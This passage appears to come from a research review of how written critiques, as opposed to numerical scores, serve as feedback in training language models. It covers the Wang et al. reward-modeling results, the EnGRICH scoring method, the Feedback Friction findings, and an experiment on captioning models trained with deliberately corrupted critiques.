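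Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In maths, a correct answer rarely came with bad reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for a guess to be likely to succeed. The rates for critiques may be somewhat high, since a critique counted as flawed if its main points didn't match a human reviewer's, even if it made a different valid point.

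Wang and colleagues gave a critic model no reward for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its main points also matched those of a human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus. They had to keep training it throughout the critic's training, because its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

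The bonus raised the 7B critic's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The critiques also became less formulaic, with more words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" and fewer such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The researchers then used the critics to train language models. On average, four AI judges preferred the answers of the model trained with the bonus critic 52% of the time and those of the model trained with the verdict-only critic 39% of the time.

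### What a single number leaves out

The bonus doesn't tell the critic which point it missed. *EnGRICH* keeps more of this detail by turning human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover. One model learns to write such lists for new examples, and another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points in these three groups, the critique's score is

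$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

For the bridge summary, the list might have two entries, the wrong date and the missing ferry. A critique that mentions only the date scores 2/3. If it also says something false about the ferry, it scores 1/2, so making a false claim lowers the score more than omitting the point.

If all of the critic's attempts reach the wrong verdict, they all score zero and the critic learns nothing from GRPO. *EnGRICH* then also uses the labels to show the critic which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again.

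The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven benchmarks, which partly overlap with those Wang and colleagues used.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, Wang and colleagues' method did hardly any better than training on verdicts alone, so its earlier gain may depend on the model or the training data. Reducing a critique to a single match-or-no-match bonus seems to waste much of its value.

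Most of *EnGRICH*'s gain comes through a numerical score, $q$. For Gemma, removing $q$ lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points, while removing the guided second tries lowered it by 1.0. A score computed from several specific points can evidently carry useful detail. The largest drop, 3.6 points, came from freezing the model that writes the lists once it had learned from the human critiques. The system then did slightly worse than training on verdicts alone, so what the model had learned from human critiques was not enough by itself.

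### How fully models act on correct critiques

An accurate critique is useful only if the learner can act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do so. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, explained each error without revealing the final answer. The model being tested had up to ten more tries.

With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. GPQA is multiple choice, and on similar tests models often kept returning to one or two wrong options instead of reaching the right answer by elimination.

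All the models still fell short of the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed. On AIME, even the best models scored 15 to 25 points below what they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. For Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, Jiang and colleagues classified between 63% and 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task, as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. They attributed most of the other errors to faulty feedback.

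The cause of this resistance is unclear. Models were no more resistant when they were confident, when a topic was familiar or when a problem needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Preventing a model from repeating earlier wrong answers helped, but only partly. Some of what the paper calls resistance may simply be inability, since a model could understand a correction to a calculation and still make another mistake. The Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy on an unfamiliar version that used base-16 rules.

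These models date from early 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. Gemini 3 Flash fixed nearly all of the errors planted by Don-Yehiya and colleagues when told how to fix them, although that task was easier because a small local change was usually enough. For complaints from real conversations, where their automatic check was unreliable, they estimated the success rate at 89% for Gemini and 53% for Qwen3 8B.

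### Training on wrong critiques

The most direct test of bad critiques is in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video captioning. Trained experts criticised captions written by a model, and the model revised them until they were accurate. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B to write captions, write critiques, and tell corrected captions from the originals.

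They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in one of three ways: replacing a true point with a false one, deleting a necessary correction, or keeping the complaint but removing the fix. The table shows the trained model's caption quality, measured by BLEU, and how often it rated the corrected caption above the original (guessing would give 50%).

| Training | Caption BLEU | Corrected caption rated higher (%) |
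|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques | 18.2 | 89.8 |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2 |
| Necessary correction deleted | 12.5 | 56.6 |
| False point added | 12.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini's own critiques, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemini's own critiques, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 |
| Corrected captions only | 12.0 | 50.9 |
| No training | 3.7 | 38.4 |

False critiques removed nearly all the benefit of training on critiques. The untrained model already preferred the original captions more strongly than the model trained on false critiques did, so the latter's score of 47.1% doesn't prove that false critiques taught it to prefer bad captions. Compared with training on captions alone, false critiques lowered this score by about four points and left caption quality unchanged. Deleting a correction did almost as much harm as adding a false one, which is another reason to worry about what critics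 leave out.

Gemini's own critiques were much less useful than the experts', even when it was given the video. The tests may favour the experts because the reference captions came from the same process as their critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer a leading model. Still, its critiques probably show the mistakes a real critic makes better than the deliberately damaged critiques do.

Cen and colleagues did not compare false critiques with equally unreliable scores, so the experiment can't show which does more harm. One reason to think critiques do is that their errors may not average out. Suppose a reader's scores for summaries are each off by 2 points in a random direction. The difference between the average score of 100 summaries that mention the ferry and that of 100 that don't will typically be off by only about 0.3 points, so the learner can still find out that the ferry matters.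 But if a critic wrongly insists every time that the council voted on 13 March, collecting 100 critiques won't correct the error. The theory of learning from critiques excludes this case by assuming that feedback is unbiased.

Scores can also be biased, and the bias doesn't average out. But a score can reward a wrong answer only after the model has written it. If the model would write "13 March" once in 1,000 tries, a score that favours this date will seldom have any effect. A false critique that gives this date may lead the model to write it on the next try, just as a correct critique saves many attempts by telling the model what to change. When a program can check the answer, training can discard wrong revisions. Programs usually can't check summaries or medical advice, so a wrong revision of these may become a training target.
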